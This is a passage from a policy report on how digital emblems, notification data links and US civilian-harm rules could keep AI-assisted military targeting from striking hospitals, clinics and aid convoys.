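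### Does US testing leave out emblems?

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no standard for measuring whether they do. Most battlefield training data shows combat and lawful targets, so protective markings "appear to be absent from training sets" or are treated as background noise. Aid convoys may look suspicious to such software because they use armoured vehicles, secure compounds and radios, and their staff talk regularly to armed groups. The article calls for a pass/fail test that software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also calls for each regional command to confirm before deployment that its systems can handle the aid groups working locally.

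The claim about missing requirements is better supported than the claim about training sets. The Pentagon does not publish its training data, so the claim about training sets is an inference, as the word "appear" indicates.

The article's examples are weaker still. In Kabul in 2021, the military struck an aid worker's car after mistaking the water jugs loaded into it for explosives. In Lebanon in November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after their family had also loaded water jugs into their car. According to the article, there is "a very real possibility" that software trained on car bombs flagged both cars, but nobody outside can know how the targets were chosen.

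The article calls confirmation bias "a common problem with AI", but the inspector general's finding on Kabul, as Voss reports it, was about the people who interpreted the car's movements. The full report is classified, so software could have played some part, though no public evidence shows that it did. The article says AI's contribution in Minab was still unclear.

Emblem recognition would probably not have helped in any of these three cases. The article describes both cars as civilian and mentions no emblem on either, and a primary school has no right to display a red cross. A better detector might have helped the World Central Kitchen convoy, the article's fourth example, but only if it had been trained to recognise the charity's logo and the drone's camera could see it. The proposed test would still be worthwhile, since hospitals and ambulances carry the emblem and the test would be cheap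 compared with the systems it checks. It should include thermal images, because software could otherwise pass and still fail to detect emblems at night.

### The ICRC's digital emblem, step by step

The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable, authenticated equivalent of the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Its purpose is to protect computer systems against cyberattacks, and it has no physical shape. The prototype, developed with the university ETH Zurich, is called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). It relies on digital signatures: an organisation signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the procedure:

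1. An authority, such as a state, signs an "endorsement" confirming that a hospital owns a certain public key and may issue emblems.
2. The hospital signs the emblem itself, a short statement that lists the protected domain names or network addresses and the dates between which it is valid. The sample emblem in the specification lasts about 31 days.
3. The hospital publishes the emblem, for instance through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
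4. A military unit that plans to attack a server looks up whether its address has an emblem.
5. The unit's software checks the signatures, the dates, the address and the endorsements. There are eight possible results, from "unsigned" to an emblem endorsed by an authority whose key the unit already trusts, such as its own government.

The emblem's expiry date is an advantage over the UN's notification lists, where a fixed site stays until someone withdraws it. If a hospital closes, it stops renewing its emblem and the emblem expires.

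The ICRC does not want any international body to control who may use the emblem. As D'Cunha and Vignati explain, national authorities decide who may display a physical red cross, and the digital version should work the same way. Hinck and colleagues would prefer the ICRC to act as a central, neutral authority that could also revoke misused emblems. The ICRC's approach fits the existing law better, but an army may not trust an emblem that only its enemy has endorsed. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), when the ICRC presented the prototype on 9 July 2026, it left the question of who would certify protected organisations to the next phase.

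### Looking without being noticed, and the problem of fakes

A pilot can look at the cross on a hospital's roof without the hospital knowing, but checking an emblem online usually leaves a trace. If a hospital's network could detect these checks, they would alert it to possible intruders, and attackers would stop checking. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require checks that the other side cannot detect. One way is to blend in with other traffic, since a DNS lookup attracts little attention if thousands of other people make similar ones.

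*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest network administrator could misuse a hospital's digital emblem. The administrator could give a military computer the address that the emblem covers, or route that computer's traffic through a protected machine, and the emblem's signature would still be valid. The ADEM rules forbid using a protected address for any other purpose, but the signature cannot enforce this.

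Their alternative uses a secure area inside the computer's processor, which adds a signed token to every encrypted connection the computer opens. An attacker who has already planted software on the machine has it connect to the attacker's own server, as malware often does, and checks for the token to see whether the machine is protected. Because every connection carries a token, nothing distinguishes the one the attacker is checking. In their prototype, the process took about 144 milliseconds per connection. The drawbacks are that the attacker has to break into a hospital's computer to learn that it is protected, and that anyone who extracts the secret key from the processor can clone the emblem. David Basin, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on ADEM, so the design is partly his response to ADEM's weaknesses.

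Violations are also harder to prove when attackers can check for an emblem without being detected. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may be able to show that its emblem was available during an attack, but not that the attacker read it. Syrian doctors shared their coordinates partly to create that kind of evidence.

### Where the standards stood in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Under the IETF charter, the group must first write requirements, then an overall architecture, then a protocol based on DNS. It was due to begin its final review of the requirements in November 2025. According to the chairs' slides from the IETF (2026) meeting on 23 July, the review was still drawing comments, and discussion of the architecture was only beginning. The requirements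 were the group's only adopted document, and ADEM was still one person's proposal. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had opened two work items of its own in December 2025.

The digital emblem's prototype is further along than the standards. NATO tested it in a military exercise in 2025, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Digital Emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace*, and several national Red Cross societies have tried it too. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that further testing will take several years. States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

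### Could it mark buildings and vehicles?

As it stands, the digital emblem would not have stopped any of the strikes at Kunduz, Deir al-Balah or Minab, because ADEM covers only services connected to a network. A hospital could have a valid emblem on its patient database, but a drone operator viewing the building through a thermal camera would not see the emblem.

The wider IETF design defines an "asset" to include places and things, and it must not assume that internet access is available. But the charter requires each emblem to identify its asset by an internet domain name, which a tent or truck doesn't have. Fainchtein and colleagues mention attaching short-range radio chips to objects as a possible later extension.

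A hospital could sign its building's coordinates instead of a network address. This would amount to an authenticated notification, which military software would still have to receive and compare with proposed targets. Vehicles are harder because someone can record an ambulance's signed emblem broadcast and replay it from an ammunition truck. Signing the current time and position as well would defeat a simple replay, but it would also reveal the ambulance's exact location to everyone in range. Certificates may also not fit on a simple tag. Hinck and colleagues put a typical certificate at one to two kilobytes and the capacity of a passive tag at about one kilobyte.

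### Misuse and exposure

Fighters have misused the physical emblem too, but misuse of a radio emblem is harder to prove because it can't be photographed, and a drone may turn away from a false signal without reporting why to its operators. Hinck and colleagues also warn that attackers could jam a hospital's beacon, or switch off their own recognition software and blame a fault. They mainly propose revocation to deal with false emblems. Devitt and colleagues expect mistaken "protected" results to be infrequent, and suggest new legal limits on deliberately causing them.

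Software that can only veto a strike limits the damage from its errors. If it misses a real emblem, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided they don't treat the lack of a warning as clearance. A false detection means someone has to take a second look, and a military target may escape. Armed forces will accept that only if false alarms are rare, which is another reason to publish error rates.

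The concern that emblems expose their bearers to attack is harder to answer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people may have feared in 1864 that marked ambulances would attract fire, and that "the opposite proved true". That precedent is reassuring where armies want to obey the law, but less so in Syria, where hospitals took down the red crescent because they believed it drew attacks. The IETF requirements let each organisation weigh the risk and remove its emblem, in principle without leaving a trace of it.

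Marking a computer system probably adds little exposure, since a hospital's website is already public. A radio beacon on a hidden field hospital would be far more dangerous, because an enemy who had used it to locate the hospital would still know the location after the beacon was switched off.

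## Proposals for a direct data link between aid agencies and targeting systems

Even a digitally signed notification can get lost if it arrives by email and someone has to enter it by hand, as in the US procedure. Several researchers have proposed a direct connection instead.

### An interface to military surveillance systems

In 2023 a position paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* proposed that armed forces give aid organisations an interface to their AI-enabled surveillance systems, which combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports. It would work roughly like this:

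1. An agency enters a site or a movement directly, instead of emailing a form.
2. The military's software checks who sent it, for instance by means of a signed credential that the military has issued to the agency.
3. The software looks for other evidence of the site. Image recognition searches satellite pictures for the hospital and its markings, and other tools search for photographs posted online, phone calls from the location and mentions in intelligence reports.
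4. The software tells the agency that it has confirmed the record and added it to the military's picture of the area, or that it has reasons to question the record.

Proponents of a direct link expect it to reduce errors in the data, which would remove a common reason warring parties have for disregarding notifications. Software could also recheck every site continuously, which analysts can't do by hand. The same channel could warn aid workers about unexploded bombs, and its records could reveal patterns of violations. Proponents also argue that states have a legal duty to build the link because they must respect and protect relief workers, but accept that other considerations could outweigh this duty.

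The reply in step 4 is probably the most valuable part, since an acknowledgement today shows only that a message reached a contact point. Step 3 is riskier because the software would find the least supporting evidence for the sites that most need a notification, such as a clinic that opened in a basement last week and has no sign on the roof or photographs online. When supporting evidence is missing, someone should ask the agency, and the record should never be dropped for that reason.

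The authors acknowledge that aid organisations may fear for their data and that a warring party is never neutral. They therefore want humanitarian principles to govern the design, though this is a goal more than a method. Militaries may fear that hackers will break in through the interface or feed it false data. The authors reply that militaries would still have a duty to protect aid workers and would need something similar to fulfil it. They also suspect that some militaries prefer the present arrangement because it lets them deny having known. They report no prototype or test.

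### A shared messaging network

Devitt and colleagues propose a network called PAUSE that none of its users would own. Its messages would follow Whiteflag, an open standard with set message types for such things as hospitals, convoys, distress calls, minefields and ceasefire requests. A convoy could report changes to its plan while on the move, which the World Central Kitchen convoy had no good way of doing.

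Whiteflag stores messages on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. Each batch of entries is mathematically tied to the one before it, so changing an old entry would mean changing everything after it. Senders can encrypt a message so that only the parties they choose can read it. If communications fail, the existing entries remain in each local copy, which is updated later. Investigators can also use the ledger to see what information was available at a given time.

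Devitt and colleagues want the network to provide undeniable proof of receipt. A ledger can prove that a military's computer received a message, but not that the officer approving a strike saw it. The encrypted location of a hidden clinic would also stay on the ledger indefinitely, and anyone who later stole the key could read it. A private log, with copies held by several organisations that don't trust one another, would give most of the benefit with less risk of exposing locations.

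The technology is still immature. Testers in 2018 rated Whiteflag at level 5 of 9 on a standard readiness scale, meaning it worked technically but needed operational trials. In early 2025 the Whiteflag Protocol project still listed draft 6 of version 1 as current, the draft that Devitt and colleagues cite from 2019.

*Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022) describes a prototype that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing in 2020. It also uses a blockchain, and agencies choose who receives their reports. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes a broader USAID system that would send records directly into military data links such as Link 16, which aircraft use to exchange tactical information. Such a system would have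 given the Kunduz gunship a second way to receive the hospital's location, if the aircraft's data link had been working.

Stanford Law School's *Humanitarian Notification Systems* says Stanford finished its part of the project in January 2023, and describes the benefits that would follow "if it is adopted". USAID closed in 2025. Lack of demand was probably a bigger obstacle than technology. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, found that militaries were not acquiring equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Lewis adds that they have invested far more in recognising their own troops than in recognising aid workers.

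### Automatic checks against public maps

Software could also compare each proposed target with public maps and flag any building that the maps and the military's database describe differently. This would need no cooperation from aid agencies, and it could find schools and clinics that nobody had reported.

Public sources held plenty of information about the school in Minab. Prospect reports that Google Earth shows a clinic and an outdoor play area near the school as early as 2017, and Just Security mentions the school's "years-long online presence". Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) treats the fact that journalists identified the school from open sources as a sign that the military could feasibly have done so too. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School*, its reporter spent about half an hour searching for the school on Google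 Earth and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit; software would be much faster.

Another strike in Iran killed 20 people at an emergency medical base in Shiraz. According to New Lines Magazine's *An Airstrike Hit an Iranian Emergency Medical Base in Shiraz, Killing 20*, Google Maps showed an emergency doctor's office right beside the strike's coordinates, and an OpenStreetMap user had made a note about the location some seven years earlier. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, so fighters could label a command post as a school, but a seven-year-old label is unlikely to be a trick for the current war.

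Public maps also have gaps and errors, especially in villages and displacement camps, but these usually differ from the ones in the military's database. To limit false alarms, the software should alert staff only when the two sources disagree about the same building, and a person should then check that building again. The military should also download the whole map in advance, because looking up targets one at a time on a company's website would reveal them.

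### What a working link needs

None of the proposals includes a full specification, but the failures in earlier cases suggest one.

| Requirement | How it would work | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Common record format | Every agency and database uses the same fields: outline, accuracy, function, dates, contact | In Syria, agencies had no detailed instructions for taking coordinates |
| Permanent identifier | A site keeps one number through every move and correction | Duplicate entries, or a correction that reaches only one of them |
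| Date and expiry | The record shows who last confirmed it, when, and until when that holds | The Minab school kept its military label for about ten years after the fence went up |
| Acknowledged receipt | Every database that stores the record reports back | The US military acknowledged MSF's email about Kunduz, but planners did not consult the list |
| Synchronisation to every copy | Each change goes to all copies, and each copy displays its age | The Kunduz gunship left without the no-strike data |
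| Repeated check just before firing | Software compares the actual aiming point with the current list | Headquarters received the Kunduz crew's coordinates but did not recognise them |
| Hold when records conflict | The software withholds clearance until someone settles the conflict | In Minab, an analyst's note contradicted the database and nothing happened |
| Named person for overrides | One identified officer signs and gives reasons | It is not public who dismissed the warnings before the Minab strike |
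| Log that nobody can alter | The system records every message, search and override | The Israeli military could not say exactly where the World Central Kitchen plan got lost |

Expiry should work differently for protection and for targeting. When a clinic's record expires, it should change to "unconfirmed" and still set off the alarm, so that staff check the site again. When the label "naval base" expires, staff should not be able to rely on it for a strike until someone reconfirms it.

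Receipts should be automatic and should confirm only that a notification has been stored, not that it has been approved. If a convoy can't leave without a receipt, withholding one becomes an easy way to stop it. *When Security Risk Management and Technology Collide* (Grace, 2023) reports interviews with aid workers, one of whom called the system in Yemen "an access constraint". Warring parties there had delayed acknowledgements and demanded excessive detail. Another interviewee thought the system had "probably saved some humanitarian lives". Grace works on the USAID-funded project, but is frank about the failings of existing systems, including notifications that agencies could not update.

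The last check before an attack should cover changes on the ground as well as the list. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that compares the images used to estimate civilian harm with images taken just before the attack, and alerts staff to differences such as extra vehicles beside a building.

The hold will meet the most resistance, because troops under fire can't wait for two databases to match. The commander on the spot could have the power to override it immediately, as long as the warning still appears and a second officer reviews the decision at once.

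### One clinic's record, from opening to move

Suppose an aid agency opens a clinic in a rented house on 1 March. It enters the building's function and outline, a telephone number that someone always answers and an expiry date of 30 April. The system numbers the record 4417 and returns a satellite picture with the outline drawn on it. The agency sees that the outline is around the house next door, corrects it and confirms. By evening, the system has received confirmation that all six military copies of the list contain version 1 of record 4417.

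On 10 April the agency prepares to move to a former shop 600 metres away. In its existing record, it lists the shop from 12 April and the house until 15 April, so that both buildings set off the alarm while staff move patients and equipment. Five of the six copies report version 2. The sixth is at a headquarters that lost its data link on 9 April, so the system warns a duty officer that this copy has not responded.

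On 16 April that headquarters proposes to strike a building 45 metres from the shop. Its copy still lists the clinic at the old house, so a search within 100 metres of the building finds nothing. But the copy is a week old and the rules set a limit of 24 hours, so the screen displays "not checked". Staff radio the regional command, where the same search finds the clinic in a different copy.

But the command's facility database lists the shop as a weapons store because of a report from the previous year. Because the two records conflict, the software holds the strike. A named officer orders a new image, sees patients queuing outside, telephones the clinic and withdraws the old label. The headquarters still wants to strike the building 45 metres away, so it chooses a smaller weapon and waits until the clinic has closed for the night. Just before release, the software checks the aircraft's aiming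 point once more.

All this depends on the agency reporting the move. If it forgets, the empty house stays protected until the expiry date prompts a call. With a 60-day expiry, the new site could go uncovered for up to two months. A 14-day expiry would cut that to two weeks, but a list of 3,000 sites would then need about 214 renewals a day instead of 50. Short expiry periods are practical only if each renewal takes a few seconds.

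### Testing the link with planted records

Lewis suggests tracking how many messages agencies send, what share of them the military acknowledges and how long that takes. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't show what happens after a message is acknowledged. The share acknowledged could have been 100% on the day in December 2015 when a strike hit an MSF clinic in Taiz, Yemen, a case Lewis also recounts. The clinic was on the no-strike list and had a logo on its roof, and MSF had telephoned its Saudi liaison when bombs began to fall nearby.

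Planting fake records would test more of the chain. An independent team would add a record for a fictitious clinic, propose a practice target beside it, and check whether the warning appears on the approving officer's and the crew's screens. Operators must not know which records are fake, and the practice target must never reach a live weapon. The team should remove the fake records afterwards, because any left in place would damage trust in the real ones.

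If the link misses a share p of records, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 trials:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the data link completes 300 trials without a miss, the team can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 percent, because a link that missed 1 percent or more would pass all 300 trials less than 5 percent of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.050. With one miss, the team would need about 475 trials in total to show a rate below 1 percent.

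Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on volume. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations a day, that rate meant one miss every five days. At 0.1 percent, there would be one every 50 days.

The trials also have to be independent. If one copy of the list fails on one day in twenty, a team that runs all 300 trials on a single day has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. The team should spread its trials over months, regions, formats and types of site, and include periods of heavy fighting and deliberate communication failures. At ten a day, 300 trials take a month and 3,000 take ten months.

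Results from planted records would fill a large gap in the research. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues, 2022) found "scant evidence-based research" on notification systems used in 11 emergencies. But planted records can't show how many real clinics are never added to the list, or whether a commander who sees a warning will respect it.

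### Data theft and operational secrecy

A single file with the location of every clinic is more attractive to a thief than scattered emails. Encryption and separate keys for each region would limit the damage from theft, but not from misuse by an authorised recipient, which aid workers feared in Syria.

Alternatively, the agencies could keep the list and let the military query it, but this would reveal the military's targets to whoever ran the search. Cryptographic methods can find matches between two lists without revealing the rest of either list to the other side. However, no design can hide the clinics from a hostile force that is allowed to query any location, because it could search everywhere. A grid of circles with a radius of 100 metres would cover an area the size of Gaza in about 18,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day, which might look like normal use in a major campaign, the force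 would have a map of the clinics in under three weeks.

Receipts could also reveal which units exist and where they are. The system can avoid this by telling the agency only that all copies are current. A phone call to a clinic shortly before a strike is harder to disguise, but if the military calls a random selection of sites every day, one more call reveals little.

### False entries and neutrality

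Fighters might steal an agency's credentials, or pressure its staff, to list an arms depot as a clinic. Signed records make such an entry traceable, and the checks against images would catch crude cases. The hold also limits the damage, since it only delays a strike until someone has looked. Devitt and colleagues' table sets out eight combinations in which a person and a machine each judge whether an object is protected. A protected object is harmed only if both miss it, but a legitimate target is spared if either one wrongly calls it protected, so armed forces will want to know the false alarm rate.

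One proposed safeguard against fakes is to have software treat a red cross on a vehicle as suspect partly because the vehicle has no official beacon. This is dangerous because it would count against every ambulance crew that had never joined the network.

Neutrality depends mostly on what agencies send. An agency that gives every party the same record of its own buildings is not taking sides. In another of Devitt and colleagues' examples, an aid organisation chooses between three roads using a map that includes anonymous reports of where armed groups are. An agency that supplied such reports would look like a scout to those groups. The link should therefore accept only information about an agency's own sites and movements, even though militaries would find reports about armed groups more useful.

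### Over-trust in an empty search result

The better the link works, the more people will rely on it when it returns no results. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes how the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* displayed an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet in 1988. The crew had data that contradicted the icon but shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Trusting a machine's conclusion over other evidence is called automation bias. An empty result may cause more of it than a wrong icon because it gives people nothing on the screen to question.

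Notification is voluntary, as Chatham House points out, so many protected sites will be missing from any list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominated targets are protected, that agencies have notified 60 percent of such sites, and that the link finds 90 percent of those. It would find 10.8 of the 20 and miss 9.2, so about one in 108 targets for which it found no match would be a protected site.

Human reviewers might normally catch 60 percent of protected sites. Without the link, they would miss 8 of the 20. With it, equally careful reviewers would miss fewer than 4. But if they relaxed because the search had found nothing, and caught only 10 percent of the sites it had missed, they would miss slightly more than 8.

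Replacing "clear" on the screen with the more accurate "No listed site within 100 metres" could help. A stronger safeguard would be to require staff to record separate, dated evidence that the building is military, and to prevent the software from accepting an empty search result as part of that evidence. The legal duty to verify targets already supports this approach, and Lewis stresses that an agency's failure to report a site, or an error in its report, does not reduce the military's responsibilities.

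## Who checks: United States rules, their enforcement and the international talks

A link between aid agencies and targeting databases works only if someone is required to build it, maintain it and answer for its failures. The United States has published the most detailed rules on these duties. In 2022, after public scrutiny of civilian deaths in US strikes, the Pentagon ordered its staff to put aid groups' locations into its intelligence databases. In 2025, it began losing the staff and funding for carrying out that order.

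### What the plan and the instruction required

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) contains 133 actions under 11 objectives, which the Pentagon meant to complete by the end of September 2025. One action made the under secretary for intelligence responsible for getting information about civilian life, including "the location and movements of humanitarian organizations", into authoritative databases such as MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS. Another was to carry that information into the systems commanders use during operations and to have those systems keep a digital record for later investigations. Under a third, commands were to practise with humanitarian notification systems in their exercises.

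The plan also asked for 15 staff for the DIA immediately, and for a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that would start with 30 and grow to between 50 and 70. Each regional command would eventually have a team of four: an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. Commands also had to counter confirmation bias by organising "red teams", independent groups that challenge the prevailing interpretation of a target.

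Four people could not have checked every target in a large war. The Iran campaign averaged 340 targets a day, so a team of four working 12-hour shifts would have had about eight minutes of one person's time for each. Such a team would do more good by correcting records before a war starts.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction the defence secretary approved that December, turned much of the plan into standing duties. Commands must have procedures for compiling, updating, distributing and using no-strike lists, and those procedures must draw on outside sources such as humanitarian notification systems. The under secretary for intelligence must ensure that staff can receive and validate information from aid organisations and add it to the databases.

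When a command learns that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians, it must promptly assess the report or open an investigation. The assessors decide whether the operation "more likely than not" caused the harm. Each regional commander sets the criteria for when to assess a strike that damages a building but hurts nobody. The instruction suggests damage to sites in the no-strike categories as a criterion but does not require commanders to use it. A command could therefore decide not to look into the bombing of an empty notified clinic, even though the bombing would be strong evidence that the no-strike list had failed.

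The paragraph on no-strike lists sets no deadline for entering a notification and does not require anyone to send the aid agency a receipt. The instruction creates no rights that outsiders can enforce in court, so an agency whose clinic was never added to the list could not sue under the instruction. This leaves enforcement to the Pentagon, its inspector general and Congress.

### The cuts and the inspector general's findings

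In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing the civilian protection centre or shrinking it drastically. The Army also recommended scrapping the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, and in June it proposed cutting the programme's funding and posts in its budget request.

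The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the defence secretary had not announced a decision on these proposals by April 2026. Parts of the department had gone ahead anyway. The Army stopped all its work on civilian harm, including a shared incident database and pay for red-team instructors. One command had given up most of its specialist staff and duties by March 2025. The steering committee in charge of the plan held its last meeting in December 2024. The Intercept (2026) quoted a defence official as saying the centre had been "hitting its stride" around then, and reported that it had trained 212 people before the cuts.

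The inspector general's report, dated 13 May 2026, concluded that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. Federal law requires the department to have a policy and follow it, but the department lacked the personnel and tools to carry out its policy and so "may not comply".

The cuts explain only part of this. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, and 15 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Even so, in February 2025 the inspectors judged seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete (six according to an appendix). By July they rated all 11 at risk, because at least one organisation responsible for each objective had stopped work.

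The objective on targeting earned its "mostly complete" rating largely because officials had issued policies and put the DIA in charge of analysing the civilian environment. The commands' own intelligence products did not yet include that analysis. A department could score well on this measure while its database still listed a school as a naval building. The inspectors did not report whether aid groups' locations had reached MIDB, which would have been the most useful test of the plan for deconfliction.

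They also finished their work in September 2025, five months before the strike on the school in Minab, so their findings cannot show that the cuts caused the strike. The wrong label was older than the plan. The published findings neither confirm nor contradict Wes Bryant's plausible claim that the cuts halted updates to the no-strike list.

In May 2026, the US commander overseeing the war in Iran said there was no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database might have helped, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out, but user tests had found it unusable before the Army stopped paying for it. The command should also have been able to check many of the reports against its own strike records and satellite images.

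### The department's reply

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, responded to a draft of the findings in December 2025. He argued that the department met one legal requirement because it had named a senior civilian official for civilian casualty policy, and another because the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He expected a review of the centre to finish by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year, and wanted both to reflect "the current leadership's priorities". The Joint Staff also said that the department already complied with federal law.

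The DoD Office of Inspector General rejected the first argument because the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it. The second argument has a similar weakness. The law gives the centre nine purposes, and the database was supposed to enable it to meet three of them, so the centre could stay open without being able to fulfil all nine.

Critics made stronger claims than the inspector general. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Just Security also concluded that the Pentagon was breaking federal law. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply, The Intercept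 (2026) reported.

There are also doubts about the inspector general's independence. The administration had dismissed the previous one, and Just Security notes concerns about the successor's ties to the administration. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Any political pressure on the office would have softened its criticism, so the criticism that remains is probably reliable.

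Both of the inspector general's recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. An inspector general can keep asking for a plan, but only Congress and the department's leaders can make the department write one or restore the posts.

### Why most targeting software escapes the autonomous-weapons directive

The Pentagon has a separate directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them.

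AI decision-support systems mostly fall outside this senior review. The directive covers weapon systems, and a program that sends an officer a list of buildings is not one. Even when similar software is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses among the targets it finds and ranks, and semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt.

A recognition model would normally need the review if it ran on a drone that attacks whatever the model identifies as a missile launcher. The same model would not need it at a headquarters where an officer approves each of its suggestions after five minutes, although the headquarters might strike far more targets.

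The directive relies on the human decision as the safeguard, which is reasonable only if the officer has time and some independent source of information. The 2023 instruction applies to these strikes because it covers all operations in which US force could harm civilians. But it regulates how commands work, and does not bar the military from buying or fielding targeting software that lacks a check against the current no-strike list.

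### What lawmakers and scholars asked for in 2026

After the Minab strike, lawmakers and scholars mainly demanded that the Pentagon release its investigation, produce a remediation plan, disclose AI's role in strikes, and pause after grave harm to civilians.

Releasing the investigation would show where the warning about the school was lost, but it would correct what people know about only one building. A remediation plan would have to find other records with the same fault. It would help to know how many facility records analysts had not compared with recent imagery, and how many of those facilities were on target lists. The closest official proposal, which Colby rejected, is the inspector general's recommendation for a plan that sets out the personnel and tools required and the risks of going without them.

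The US military keeps no record of which strikes relied on Maven, so a rule requiring it to disclose AI's role would first have to require it to log that role. The action plan's digital record of operations could have provided this log if it had included what the software recommended and which warnings it displayed. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

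A pause is the most contentious demand. Hudson complained in an opinion article that the Iran war had no civilian "stop rule". By CENTCOM's counts, US forces struck roughly 7,000 more targets after military investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces had hit the school.

Commanders would object that stopping a whole campaign endangers their troops, and that an enemy who knew the rule could try to provoke a pause by placing forces among civilians. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. After a strike on a protected site, forces could suspend planned attacks on buildings whose records had the same weakness, such as an overdue check, until analysts had looked at recent images. Missile launchers and fighters attacking US troops would be exempt. The rule would mainly delay attacks on buildings, which forces could usually still strike a few days later.

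### The annual defence bill

Congress's main opportunity to impose any of this was the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the full Senate on 15 June. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes both the Senate and House versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

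One of two relevant Senate provisions, from Senator Mark Kelly, aims to ensure that humans retain authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). It would guard against software firing on its own in the future, but it would probably not have prevented the strike on the school, since people very likely approved it.

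The other provision would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department hands over information about its operations (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). That information includes the Minab investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Withholding travel money puts personal pressure on the secretary without interrupting military operations. But the Pentagon could give Congress a classified report, and aid agencies would learn nothing from it.

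Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed senators' steps to regulate military AI but warned that important gaps in protecting civilians remained. Neither provision deals with the quality of the no-strike list or the handling of humanitarian notifications.

Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House had passed its own version by the end of that month (Ioanes, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so neither Senate provision was law yet.

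### Does the duty to verify require special measures for AI?

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I applies at every stage of using these systems, including long before an officer sees a proposed target. Some of the necessary precautions are specific to the software and do not depend on its operator. Wolf uses reports about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as illustrations, without assuming they are accurate.

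The first two columns below follow Wolf's stages. The third applies them to the failures in earlier cases.

| Stage | What people decide | A possible precaution for aid workers and sites |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups or objects are lawful targets | Lawyers explicitly exclude medical and relief staff |
| Method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software sort the possible targets | Commanders rule out phone data where it cannot give a precise location |
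| Features | Which signs count as evidence | Developers test whether rescue crews' calling patterns raise their scores |
| Classification | Whether this person or object belongs to the target group | Analysts see any notification beside the evidence for attacking |
| Identification and location | Whether this is the right target, and where it is | Software repeats the no-strike check at the latest location |

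The opposing view is that existing law and command responsibility are enough. Israel argues that its officers verify a target the same way whether or not AI proposed it, and that critics should judge the whole process. Article 57 names no technology, so it covers new tools without amendment. It also places the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack, who cannot pass it to a machine. A separate list of AI rules could go out of date quickly, or encourage officers to think that completing it is all the law requires.

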